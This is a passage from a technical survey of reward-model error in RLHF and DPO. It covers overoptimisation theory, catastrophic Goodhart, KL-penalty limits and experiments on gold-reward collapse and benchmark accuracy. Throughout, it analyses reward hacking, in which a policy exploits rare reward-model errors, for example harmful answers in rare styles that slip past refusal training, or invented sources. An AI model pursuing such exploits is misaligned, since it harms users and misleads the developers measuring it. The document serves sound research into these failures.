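Developers cannot reach an error of 10⁻³², so the practical case is a fixed error level. Suppose some bad policy has a regret of at least L, and the responses it uses have a total probability below ε_abs under μ. A reward function that gives these responses the highest possible reward and equals r* everywhere else has an error below ε_abs. The bad policy is optimal for this reward function, so μ is unsafe.

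Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. Annotators penalise harmful answers, but harmful answers can come in many styles, for instance in another language or with a cat emoji in place of every space. At least one style will be very rare in the data. A reward model can overvalue that style with almost no increase in training error, and the policy can then learn to use it.

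If there are enough such styles, no data distribution is safe. Suppose at least 1/ε_abs policies each have a regret of L or more, and no two of them ever give the same response to the same prompt. Their shares of μ add up to at most 1, so at least one of them has a share of at most ε_abs. With an error level of 0.001, a thousand harmful styles are enough. Moving data between styles only changes which style is uncovered. More data can still help by lowering the error, since the result assumes a fixed error level.

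For optimisation without a penalty, they also find conditions that are both necessary and sufficient, and these are linear in the probabilities under μ. A small case shows what they look like. Let responses a, b and c have true rewards 1, 0.5 and 0, and let L be 0.6, so that only a policy that uses c breaks the limit. A reward function makes c optimal if c ties for first place. The cheapest ways to arrange a tie are to raise c to 1, to move a and c to 0.5, or to lower a and b to 0. The distribution is therefore safe if and only if

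μ(c) > ε_abs, (μ(a) + μ(c)) / 2 > ε_abs and μ(a) + μ(b)/2 > ε_abs.

At an error level of 0.05, a dataset with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% for a, b and c is safe, but one with probabilities of 90%, 8% and 2% is not, even though it contains more of the best response. A safe dataset must include enough bad responses that scoring them wrongly would noticeably raise the average error. In realistic problems, developers cannot compute these conditions because the coefficients depend on the unknown r*.

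### The same result for RLHF with a KL penalty

Fluri and colleagues extend the negative result to standard RLHF, where the reward model has to predict annotators' choices only approximately and the policy is trained with a KL penalty. If the reference policy gives every response a positive probability, and for each prompt some bad response is sufficiently unlikely, then the data that policy generates are unsafe. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models put most of their probability on a tiny fraction of possible responses.

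A calculation shows why the penalty does not prevent the failure. Let a bad response have a probability q under the reference policy, and let all other responses have the same learned reward. For the bad response to reach a share of 99%, its learned reward must exceed the others by about

β · ( ln(1/q) + ln 99 ).

For β = 0.1 and q = 10⁻⁶, the required advantage is 1.84. If the true rewards are all equal, this advantage is entirely error, and it adds about 3 · 10⁻⁶ to the average squared error. For q = 10⁻¹², the required advantage rises to 3.22, but its contribution to the average falls to about 10⁻¹¹. The contribution falls because the squared error is weighted by q, and the required error grows only logarithmically in 1/q.

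The argument depends on learned rewards that can go well beyond the range of the true ones. If developers clip r̂ to lie between 0 and 1, the optimum can multiply a probability by at most e^(1/β), as noted earlier. At β = 0.1, responses with a total probability of 10⁻⁶ can rise to at most 2.2%, and those with a total of 10⁻¹² remain negligible. Clipping removes the most extreme constructions but does not change the 0.1% example, where the learned rewards already lie between 0 and 1.

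### Why a limit on KL divergence is weak protection

The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), while the bounds on reward error depend on the ratio itself. Suppose a policy gives 1% of its answers from a set with a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy and otherwise answers as before. Its divergence is only 0.22 nats, but the largest ratio is 10¹⁰ and the average coverage coefficient C_avg is about 10⁸. More generally, Song and colleagues state that a policy within K nats of the reference policy can have a ratio as large as e^(K/π(y|x)) for a response y. If the policy gives y with a probability of 1%, one nat allows a ratio of about e¹⁰⁰.

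A large ratio on 1% of answers does limited harm if true rewards are bounded. A KL limit also restricts the share of answers that can come from a rare set, which helps when the limit is tight. With a limit of one nat, flawed responses in the 0.1% example can make up about 22% of answers, and a set with an original probability of 10⁻¹² can make up about 4%. With a limit of 6.9 nats, all the policy's responses can be flawed. The PPO-trained summarisation model described earlier was about 27 nats from its starting policy, and at that distance a policy can draw all its answers from a set with an original probability of 2 · 10⁻¹².

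*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) compares the KL penalty with one that adds the chi-squared divergence, which grows with the ratio and not just its logarithm. If rewards span a range R, the ratio at the optimum can reach about e^(R/β) under the KL penalty but only about 1 + R/β under the combined one. In the 0.1% example with β = 0.05, the combined penalty would limit flawed responses to about 0.9% of the output instead of 96%. Part of this difference arises because the combined penalty is stricter overall at the same β, which keeps the policy closer to μ. But the chi-squared term also specifically discourages large increases in the probability of rare responses, which the KL penalty penalises only lightly.

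### How DPO can leave the data

DPO can shift probability to responses outside the dataset without increasing its loss, and Song and colleagues use this to construct a failure case. Suppose the reference policy gives only two responses, y₁ and y₂, and never a third, y₃. Suppose also that DPO's implicit reward is too low by √ε for both y₁ and y₂, with no error in the constant for the prompt, so that the average squared error is ε. An implicit reward is β times a log-ratio, so the policy gives each of these responses e^(−√ε/β) times the probability it would have at the true optimum. The remaining probability goes to y₃, which makes up 27% of the output when ε = 0.001 and β = 0.1.

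Since the reference policy never produces y₃, the KL divergence is infinite, and the policy's value after subtracting the penalty is minus infinity. A similar result has been proved for identity preference optimisation (IPO), which also trains the policy directly on a fixed set of comparisons. For IPO, the failure can occur even when the policy minimises the loss exactly with unlimited data.

The divergence is infinite only because the example gives y₃ zero probability under the reference policy, and a language model normally gives every string some probability. The shift to y₃ does not depend on that zero. If the reference policy gave y₃ a probability of 10⁻¹², the same policy would still produce y₃ about 27% of the time, at a divergence of several nats, and the error on y₃ would have almost no weight in ε.

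Song and colleagues also bound each method's regret under the coverage it needs. If global coverage holds with coefficient C, DPO's regret is at most of order C · √ε. For RLHF, if the learned reward stays between −R′ and R′, the optimised policy lies within 2R′/β nats of the reference policy. It is therefore enough to cover the policies within that distance, which they call local coverage. RLHF's regret bound has the same form as DPO's, with a coefficient that is never larger than C and can be much smaller.

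Local coverage can still be a demanding condition. With R′ = 1 and β = 0.1, the permitted distance is 20 nats, which is enough for a policy to answer only from a set of responses that has probability 2 · 10⁻⁹ under the reference policy. Song and colleagues say that the RLHF bound is never vacuous because the coefficient is finite, but a finite coefficient can give a regret bound far above the largest possible regret.

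Their experiments show that DPO's lack of control over the divergence also matters in practice. On Reddit summarisation with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the policy trained with DPO ended 69 nats from the reference policy. Adding a KL penalty computed on the policy's own samples reduced this to 49 nats and raised the win rate judged by GPT-4 from 44% to 51%.

One conjecture is that RLHF needs more than coverage of the optimal policy, because the KL penalty does not make it cautious enough. Later theory is consistent with this but does not prove it. According to *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (Ji, Di and colleagues, 2026), coverage of the optimal policy is sufficient for a pessimistic method. Without pessimism, the known guarantee requires a number of samples that grows like e^(1/β)/β, where β is the strength of the KL penalty and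 rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing β from 0.1 to 0.05 multiplies the required number of samples by about 44,000.

### The exponential moment of the error

The effect of an error on the KL-penalised optimum has an exact formula. Let π° be the optimal policy for r* and π̂ the optimal policy for r̂, both with the same β and reference policy, and let d be the signed error r̂ − r*. Dividing one optimum by the other shows that

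π̂(y|x) is proportional to π°(y|x) · e^( d(x, y)/β ).

Learning from an imperfect reward therefore reweights the ideal policy by the exponential of the error. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, also treats RLHF as an exponential reweighting and argues that it can amplify errors when the learned reward differs from true quality.

Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, derive the size of the resulting loss. Their aim is to predict the outcome of reinforcement learning on a new reward by combining policies already trained on other rewards, so they need to know what happens when the combination matches the new reward imperfectly. In the present notation, the loss in the penalised true objective on a given prompt is

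β · KL(π̂ ‖ π°) = β · ln E_π̂[ e^(−d/β) ] + E_π̂[ d ].

If the errors are small compared with β, this is approximately the variance of d under π̂, divided by 2β. Average squared error is then the right measure, provided it is computed on responses from π̂. If some errors are large compared with β, the approximation fails. The two reward models introduced earlier, both with ε = 0.001, show the difference.

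| β | Loss when every score is off by 0.032 | Loss when 0.1% of scores are off by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.002 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.116 |
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.800 |

Hamidieh and colleagues warn about a rare exploit, a response with a large error that the policy sometimes produces but that is missing from the sample used to check the fit. Such a response can dominate the exponential term without changing the measured average at all. To see this for an overvalued response, exchange the roles of the two rewards, which gives

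KL(π° ‖ π̂) = ln E_π°[ e^(d/β) ] − E_π°[ d ] / β.

Suppose π° gives a certain response once in 10,000 answers, r̂ overvalues that response by 2, and β = 0.1. This error adds only 0.0004 to the mean squared error under π°, and a check on 1,000 answers would miss the response 90% of the time. Yet the error puts the optimal policies for r̂ and the true reward 10.8 nats apart.

A uniform bound on the error avoids the problem. If no score is off by more than u, Hamidieh and colleagues show that the divergence KL(π̂ ‖ π°) is at most u²/(2β²), which is 0.05 nats for u = 0.032 and β = 0.1. With only a mean squared error ε° under π° and a largest possible error B, Bennett's inequality gives, for errors that average zero,

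E_π°[ e^(d/β) ] ≤ 1 + ( ε° / B² ) · e^(B/β).

The exponential moment is guaranteed to stay small only if ε° is well below B² · e^(−B/β). For B = 1, this threshold is 0.018 at β = 0.25, 0.000045 at β = 0.1 and 2 · 10⁻⁹ at β = 0.05, and halving β squares it. The 0.1% example fits this pattern, since its error of 0.001 is well below the first threshold and far above the other two.

### Heavy-tailed errors

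If the error has no upper bound, the exponential moment can be infinite for every β. This happens when the error has a heavy upper tail, meaning the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential e^(−st). *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then reach an arbitrarily high expected score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

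Kwa and colleagues construct a policy that raises the probability of scores above t to c/t, for a constant c. Suppose the error exceeds t with probability t⁻³, for t of at least 1. A policy that raises the share of answers with errors above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% gains 15 points of expected score, and its KL divergence from the original policy is only 0.15 nats. If instead one answer in 100,000 has an error above a million, the policy still gains 15 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats. The true reward barely changes, since nearly all answers are the same as before. They call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

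A small average error does not rule out a large loss. In this example the mean squared error is 3, and dividing every error by 100 reduces it to 0.0003. The tail of the error distribution remains heavy, so high scores are still possible with almost no divergence.

Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that, with a fixed penalty coefficient, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case the true reward might grow too. They are more worried about training that holds the divergence near a target value, because the policy can then raise its score by making rare errors more extreme while losing some quality elsewhere.

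Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, lowering β can raise the expected true reward as high as one likes. Both conditions on the error matter. In one of their examples, the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error in the learned reward is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. This error is light-tailed and averages zero at every level of true reward, but it is not independent of the true reward. A very high score is much more likely to come from a mediocre response with a large error than from an exceptional response, so selecting ever higher scores does not raise the average true reward without limit. They say the average tends to 0, although the tail of the normal distribution implies a limit of 1.

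### What training might rule out

Most of these failures require a reward function that is accurate on nearly all the data but wrong in the specific place that causes the failure. Fluri and colleagues describe their analysis as worst-case. They treat training as a black box, do not consider how likely it is to produce such a reward function, and expect deep learning to do better than the worst case. They also suggest that their RLHF theorem shows that the biases of standard RLHF's training method do not prevent these failures. The theorem does not establish this, because although it uses RLHF's loss and penalty, it still considers every reward function with a low enough loss, whether or not gradient descent on a pretrained network would find it.

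A training method's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the data equally well, and it probably excludes many of the constructed failures. A pretrained network is likely to represent a harmful answer with emojis between the words much as it represents the plain version, so training that lowers one's score should lower the other's. In an example from Song and colleagues, three responses have the feature vectors (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). If the data show that the second is better than the first, a linear model must rank the third higher still, without any data on it, which is correct if the true reward is also linear.

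Inductive bias makes isolated errors less likely, but it can also produce systematic ones. Suppose annotators prefer answers with sources, and nearly all the sources in the data are real. The simple rule that answers with sources are better fits these comparisons, and a reward model that learns it will overvalue answers with invented sources. This error can arise without an adversary choosing it, and it affects a whole class of responses that a policy can easily produce, unlike a wrong score on an arbitrary string of tokens.

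A clear gap between the best response and the rest is another possible defence. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (2025) splits the regret of a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response by the size of this gap, since regret arises only where the learned reward changes the choice. If the best response leads by 0.3 and no score is off by more than 0.1, the choice remains correct. Such a gap protects against many small errors, but in the 0.1% example an error of 1 would outweigh any gap below 1.

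Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open, trained reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, have heavy tails. The larger model scored 16,000 responses generated by Llama 7B-chat, and its scores looked approximately normal, and so light-tailed. On 30,000 sequences of random tokens, it was unclear whether the larger model's scores were heavy-tailed, while the smaller model's looked light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 points of expected score, with a divergence of 13.35 nats.

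This is evidence against the most extreme failure in two fairly small models, but weaker evidence against moderate failures. A flaw with a probability of one in 100,000 would be absent from 16,000 samples about 85% of the time, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The tests also measured scores rather than errors, because the true rewards were unknown. In the 0.1% example, the scores are all 0.5 or 1, so their distribution has no tail, yet strong optimisation still leads almost entirely to flawed responses. Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of true quality in practice, and conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

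## What experiments show about held-out accuracy and the resulting policy

Testing whether real reward models fail under optimisation requires the true reward of many responses from the optimised policy, and having humans judge them all would be expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human annotators, and many later experiments use the same design.

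### Gold reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human labellers and treated its score as the true or "gold" reward. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, the one with the higher gold score was labelled as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller model, using either best-of-n sampling or PPO without a KL penalty.

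As the policy moved away from its starting point, the learned reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b for fitted coefficients, the gold reward followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n and d · (a − b · ln d) for PPO.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), where the gold reward is a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles the peak reward and quadruples the divergence at which it occurs. Larger reward models had smaller values of b. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

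These curves show error averaged over the optimised policy's responses, whereas validation loss is averaged over the training distribution. The gap between the learned and gold scores is the amount by which r̂ overvalues the resulting policy, the third term in the earlier decomposition of true regret. Gao, Schulman and Hilton suspected that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training data. They compared validation loss with the gold reward at n = 1,000 and found what they call weak evidence for this. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the loss stayed close to chance and optimisation raised the gold reward only slightly.

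Random noise alone would not explain the fall. If the learned reward equals the gold reward plus independent noise, and the gold reward and noise are normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of learned reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so the expected gold reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the fall mainly to responses outside the training distribution. For example, longer answers might always be better in the data, so the reward model continues to score longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping.

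They also found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach the same gold reward, so a safe divergence limit for one method is little guide to a safe limit for the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold reward at a given divergence, though they caution that this result may depend on the training settings. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

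### What later replications changed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found no simple rule for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They model responses as having independent, normally distributed true rewards with standard deviation σ. If a policy may move at most K nats from its starting point, its expected reward can rise by at most

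σ · √(2K).

The data impose a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and in this model they provide no information about any other response. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the gain is at most

σ · √( 2 · ln(1 + 2pM) ).

With M = 300,000 and p = 0.001, the second limit is 3.6σ, and a divergence of 6.4 nats is enough to reach it. Increasing the divergence further has no guaranteed benefit and exposes the policy to more of the reward model's errors.

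Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, which they trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They evaluated best-of-n sampling on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest reward model, the highest gold reward along each curve grew linearly with √(ln M), and this rule explained 99.2% of the variation. A rule based on ln M explained 99.0%, and one based on M itself only 57.1%. The general pattern also held when the gold model's labels were drawn at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which changed 33.6% of them.

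More data helps, but with steeply diminishing returns. Repeating the gain made between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons if the √(ln M) rule continues to hold, or 150 million under the ln M rule. The two rules fit about equally well for the smallest reward model, so the experiment does not establish which forecast to use.

The number of prompts also grows with the number of comparisons, since each prompt supplies 300 pairs. The smallest dataset covers two prompts and the largest 1,000, so greater prompt diversity may account for much of the gain. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing samples instead of training a policy. This limits the divergence to about 9 nats and excludes any response too rare to appear among the 8,192 samples. They also used the gold reward to locate each peak, which developers could not do because they do not have it.

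Other work extended the finding to methods without a separate reward model. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues asked whether a slight drop in performance during training was a case of overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues report that a 2024 study found the same rise and fall for such methods, and they cite evidence that ensembles and pessimistic scoring reduce the harm.

### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

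Before training a policy, developers can check how often a reward model picks the better response in held-out comparisons. This accuracy is an average over those comparisons and, unlike ε, ignores the size of each error. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this accuracy predicts what people think of the resulting policy.

One experiment used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The starting model produced 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts, and each reward model scored them. Each copy was then trained with DPO on pairs made up of its reward model's top-scoring response and another response to the same prompt. The trained policies were put on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, and received 12,190 votes in six days.

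The starting model had an Arena score of 1178. Five of the trained policies scored higher, the best at 1216, and four scored between 1172 and 1176. On the Arena's Elo-type scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of votes. The four lower scores are within the margin of error of the starting model's, so the reward models behind them probably did no great harm, but they produced no visible benefit either. One of these four was the largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model also produced a better policy than a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

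Frick and colleagues then looked for measurements that predicted this ranking. Scores on RewardBench, the most widely used benchmark at the time, correlated negatively with the ranking. Accuracy on 16,038 human votes about other models' responses was the best predictor, and they report a correlation of 77% for their benchmark. A reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories, such as mathematics or difficult prompts, predicted the outcome better than its average across categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any area in which the reward model is weak.

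With only nine reward models, however, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. The researchers also compared many combinations of metrics and categories, so at least one high correlation was more likely to appear by chance. The study gives good evidence that benchmarks can mislead, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement.

Optimisation methods also differ in how much they depend on the reward model's accuracy. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of which require the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four. They evaluated 113 reward models on it and used each one to choose the best of 16 responses in seven tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Benchmark scores correlated with average test results at 0.87.

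The results were different with PPO, which Malik and colleagues used to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with each of 17 reward models. They averaged each resulting policy's scores over nine tests. The policy scored 54.1 before training, and a version trained with DPO scored 60.3. Very poor reward models produced worse policies than DPO did, but those with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies about as good as the DPO version. Malik and colleagues note that Ivison and others made a similar observation in 2024.

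Some reward models with high benchmark scores produced poor policies when they had been built from a different model lineage than the policy, or when their training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A developer who took the top model on the leaderboard could therefore get a worse policy. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the recipe of a successful reward model to one's own starting model.

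The difference between the two methods fits the theory, since best-of-16 sampling stays close to the starting policy and PPO can move much further from it. PPO also depends on the size of score differences, which accuracy does not measure. But the PPO results understate overoptimisation because Malik and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, so a policy that improved and then collapsed would still receive its peak score.

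### Reward variance and slow optimisation

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still teach slowly. Suppose a policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each. The expected reward changes with the log-odds of the better response at a rate of

p · (1 − p) · (r₁ − r₂),

where p is its probability and r₁ − r₂ the reward difference. With scores of 1 and 0 the rate is 0.25, and with scores of 0.51 and 0.49 it is 0.005. Both reward models have perfect accuracy, but training initially proceeds 50 times faster with the first.

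Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, analyse this effect through the reward variance, which is the variance of the learned reward over the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that, with other quantities fixed, the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold makes this minimum time ten times longer. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the variance, so a fair comparison requires a common scale. Even then, the variance can be low if the large score differences are between responses the policy almost never produces.

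The main experiment used a policy with 2.8 billion parameters and treated ArmoRM, a public reward model, as the true reward. Five reward models were trained on different mixtures of the policy's own responses (on-policy pairs) and responses from an existing dataset (off-policy pairs). The true reward was also compressed to make a version that ranks all responses correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The table shows three of the five mixtures and both versions of the true reward.

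| Reward used for training | Reward variance | On-policy accuracy | Off-policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on 100% on-policy pairs | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Trained on 50% on-policy pairs | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Trained on 0% on-policy pairs | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| True reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

The compressed true reward improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate learned rewards. For about the first two passes over the data, one learned reward raised the true reward faster than training directly on the true reward did. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with off-policy accuracy. A combination of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation with the gain, at 0.94.

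The negative correlation comes from a handful of reward models, including one built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship depends on which reward models one includes. The correlation therefore does not mean that accuracy is harmful.

Slow optimisation and the exploitation of errors are separate failures, though both can appear in the same experiment. When variance is low, the learned and true rewards both stay nearly flat, and longer training may still help. A policy that exploits errors raises the learned reward while the true reward stalls or falls, and longer training makes the policy worse. Razin and colleagues found that training on some learned rewards raised the true reward at first, but the true reward later levelled off or fell. Reward models with high off-policy but low on-policy accuracy tended to cause this failure.

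In a further experiment with four public reward models, the best one depended on the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It produced the largest rise in learned reward, but because it was inaccurate, this did not lead to a higher true reward. Variance determines how fast a policy can change, and the reward model's accuracy on the policy's own responses helps determine whether the change is an improvement.

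Razin and colleagues also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n sampling, because the method uses only the ranking of responses. This may partly explain why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-16 results better than PPO results. Reward variance could also contribute to the problems Malik and colleagues found with mismatched model families, since a reward model that gives clearly different rewards to one policy's responses may give nearly equal rewards to another's.

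### Errors among the highest scores

Accuracy weights every benchmark pair equally, while an optimised policy concentrates on responses with high scores. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, calculate how this affects the KL-penalised optimum. They assume that true rewards for the starting policy's responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the reward model assigns the same range of scores in a different order. The optimum's KL divergence from the starting policy then depends only on β. Its win rate against that policy is the average true reward, with each response weighted by e^(r̂/β).

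The following values apply their formula to four reward models and add the average squared error ε under the starting policy.

| Order of the learned rewards | ε | Win rate at β = 0.1 (1.3 nats) | Win rate at β = 0.02 (2.9 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 90% | 98% |
| Best 10% of responses reversed | 0.0003 | 89% | 92% |
| Worst 90% of responses reversed | 0.243 | 64% | 97% |
| Best 90% of responses reversed | 0.243 | 20% | 12% |

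Under strong optimisation, reversing the worst 90% leads to a better policy than reversing the best 10%, even though it produces an average error more than 700 times as large. Reversing the best 90% produces the same average error as reversing the worst 90% but ruins the policy. Under weaker optimisation, errors further down the ranking still matter, as the win rate of 64% shows.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that overoptimisation comes mainly from errors in the high-reward region. The weight in the formula depends on the *learned* reward, so the result concerns responses that the reward model scores highly, whatever their true quality. Their assumptions make high learned reward harder to distinguish from high true reward, because two responses with equal true rewards must receive equal scores. In the earlier 0.1% example, the flawed responses have the lowest true reward and the highest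 learned reward. Ranking the excellent responses correctly among themselves would not help in that case unless the reward model also scored the flawed ones below them.

The proposed remedy is to have GPT-4.1 write a rubric of weighted yes-or-no criteria for each prompt. A smaller model checks which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the weighted share met. To help the rubric distinguish between high-scoring responses, GPT-4.1 compares two strong responses from other models and revises the criteria to separate them. In one medical example, two answers both scored 18 out of 20. After revisions that included a new requirement to mention urgent imaging, they scored 25 and 22 out of 27.

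Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical prompts and used GPT-4.1 to judge it against Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. They also used HealthBench, a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria.

| Reward for medical prompts | Win rate | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model, policy's own responses | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Bradley–Terry model, with added responses from a stronger model | 30.7% | 0.303 |
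| Initial rubrics | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair of good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Rubrics refined with one pair of excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Rubrics refined with four varied pairs of excellent responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Refining the rubrics also raised win rates on general prompts, from 31.3% to 39.7%, and in finance, from 37.2% to 49.6%. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.

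Zhang and colleagues measured how often the rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on pairs of responses from the stronger Qwen3-8B and on pairs from the base model, to see where the rubrics had improved. Four varied pairs raised accuracy from 40.3% to 47.9% on the stronger responses and from 66.2% to 69.8% on the weaker ones. Ties counted as errors, so accuracy below 50% does not mean the rubric did worse than guessing.

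These results are consistent with the theory but do not establish accuracy on the top responses as the cause, because accuracy on weaker responses improved too. Four less varied pairs gave slightly higher accuracy on the stronger responses (49.2%) but a worse medical policy. Refinement may also pass on knowledge from the stronger models, since a criterion that requires urgent imaging gives the policy medical information as well as ranking its answers.

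### Implicit rewards on unfamiliar data

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared how accurately DPO's implicit reward and explicit reward models distinguish preferred from rejected answers. Both could fit the training data, but the implicit reward generalised less well, especially when the validation data came from a different distribution. Across five such settings, its accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

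If these figures are percentage points, the average gap means 30 more wrongly ranked pairs in every 1,000. The difference is modest, but equal accuracy on familiar data would not have revealed it. Rafailov and colleagues had reported early signs that policies trained with DPO and PPO generalise similarly, and called for a fuller study. Both findings can hold, because one concerns the ranking of given answers and the other the quality of the answers a policy produces.

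The gap matters most when developers use the implicit reward to label new responses, as they can in iterative DPO, which adds new pairs in each round. Lin and colleagues recommend an explicit reward model for this purpose. The sample-size test by Shi and colleagues, described earlier, also favoured an explicit reward model, but they did not repeat these five comparisons under distribution shift.

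### When the true reward is another model

Using a gold model as the true reward r* gives researchers an exact and repeatable score for any response, which human annotators cannot provide. Researchers can then measure the gap between r̂ and r* at every stage of training. This setup does not measure the gap between the gold model and human judgment. If the gold model scores responses higher for citing invented sources, a policy can learn to invent them while its gold reward rises.

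Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their results do not cover the difference between labels and human intentions, which arises, for instance, when annotators choose an answer that only appears to be what they wanted. They also warn that reward models may be correlated with one another. Their gold model and the smaller ones all came from the GPT-3 series, so the smaller models may have imitated the gold model more easily than they would have imitated people. If so, the experiment underestimates overoptimisation. Aouad and colleagues used a gold model based on Llama and smaller models based on Qwen, which makes a shared origin less of a concern, but their gold reward still comes from a model rather than from people.

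Zhang and colleagues found that adding a stronger model's responses to the Bradley–Terry training data raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, by 3.9 points but did not improve the HealthBench score. They suspect that the reward model had learned superficial features that appeal to a language-model judge. The refined rubrics improved both measures, which makes their benefit more credible even though GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results.

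Some evidence of overoptimisation does not depend on a gold model. Frick and colleagues also tested reward models on programming problems, where unit tests determine whether an answer is correct. As the number of candidates grew towards 32, many of the reward models began to select worse programs. Two of the nine reward models in their training experiment scored the correct program higher only 44% and 49% of the time. These failures occurred within about 2.5 nats of the starting policy, a much smaller distance than PPO often covers.

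The human votes that Frick and colleagues collected are the most direct check on policy quality, but they cover only one 8-billion-parameter starting model, trained with DPO on a fixed set of responses. Frick and colleagues note that PPO may carry a greater risk of overoptimisation and place different demands on the reward model. Malik and colleagues used PPO and judged most of the results with tests that have checkable answers, but they kept only the best checkpoints. None of these experiments used human judges to evaluate a PPO-trained policy after its performance had peaked.

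## When average accuracy is enough, and what is done when it is not

Whether a given average error is acceptable depends on how much harm a bad response does. Suppose each good response provides 0.1 units of benefit and 300 responses in a million fail. If each failure does 1 unit of harm, a million responses provide about 100,000 units of benefit and do 300 units of harm. If each failure does 1,000 units of harm, the total harm is 300,000 units, which exceeds the benefit.

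### Low-stakes decisions

Paul Christiano, a co-author of early work on learning rewards from human preferences, calls a situation low-stakes if very little depends on any small number of decisions. Developers then need to care only about the system's average behaviour over a period much longer than they need to collect new data and retrain it.

To make this precise, let U_t(y) be the expected value of the outcome if the system gives output y at step t and an aligned system makes every later decision. Let ρ be the largest difference a single output can make to this value, T the number of decisions, and k the number of decisions that pass before a model trained on new data replaces the old one. The low-stakes goal is to lose at most an amount of order

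ρ · k · √T

in total, compared with an aligned system.

U_t is defined by assuming aligned behaviour after step t, so U_t(aligned output) − U_t(actual output) is the loss from the decision at step t alone, and the total loss is the sum of these differences over all steps. By a result from online learning theory, if the loss functions are convex, gradient descent on the decisions as they arrive has a total loss that exceeds that of the best fixed model by at most an amount of order √T. With ρ = 1, k = 100 and a constant of 1, the average loss per decision is at most 0.1 after a million decisions and 0.01 after 100 million.

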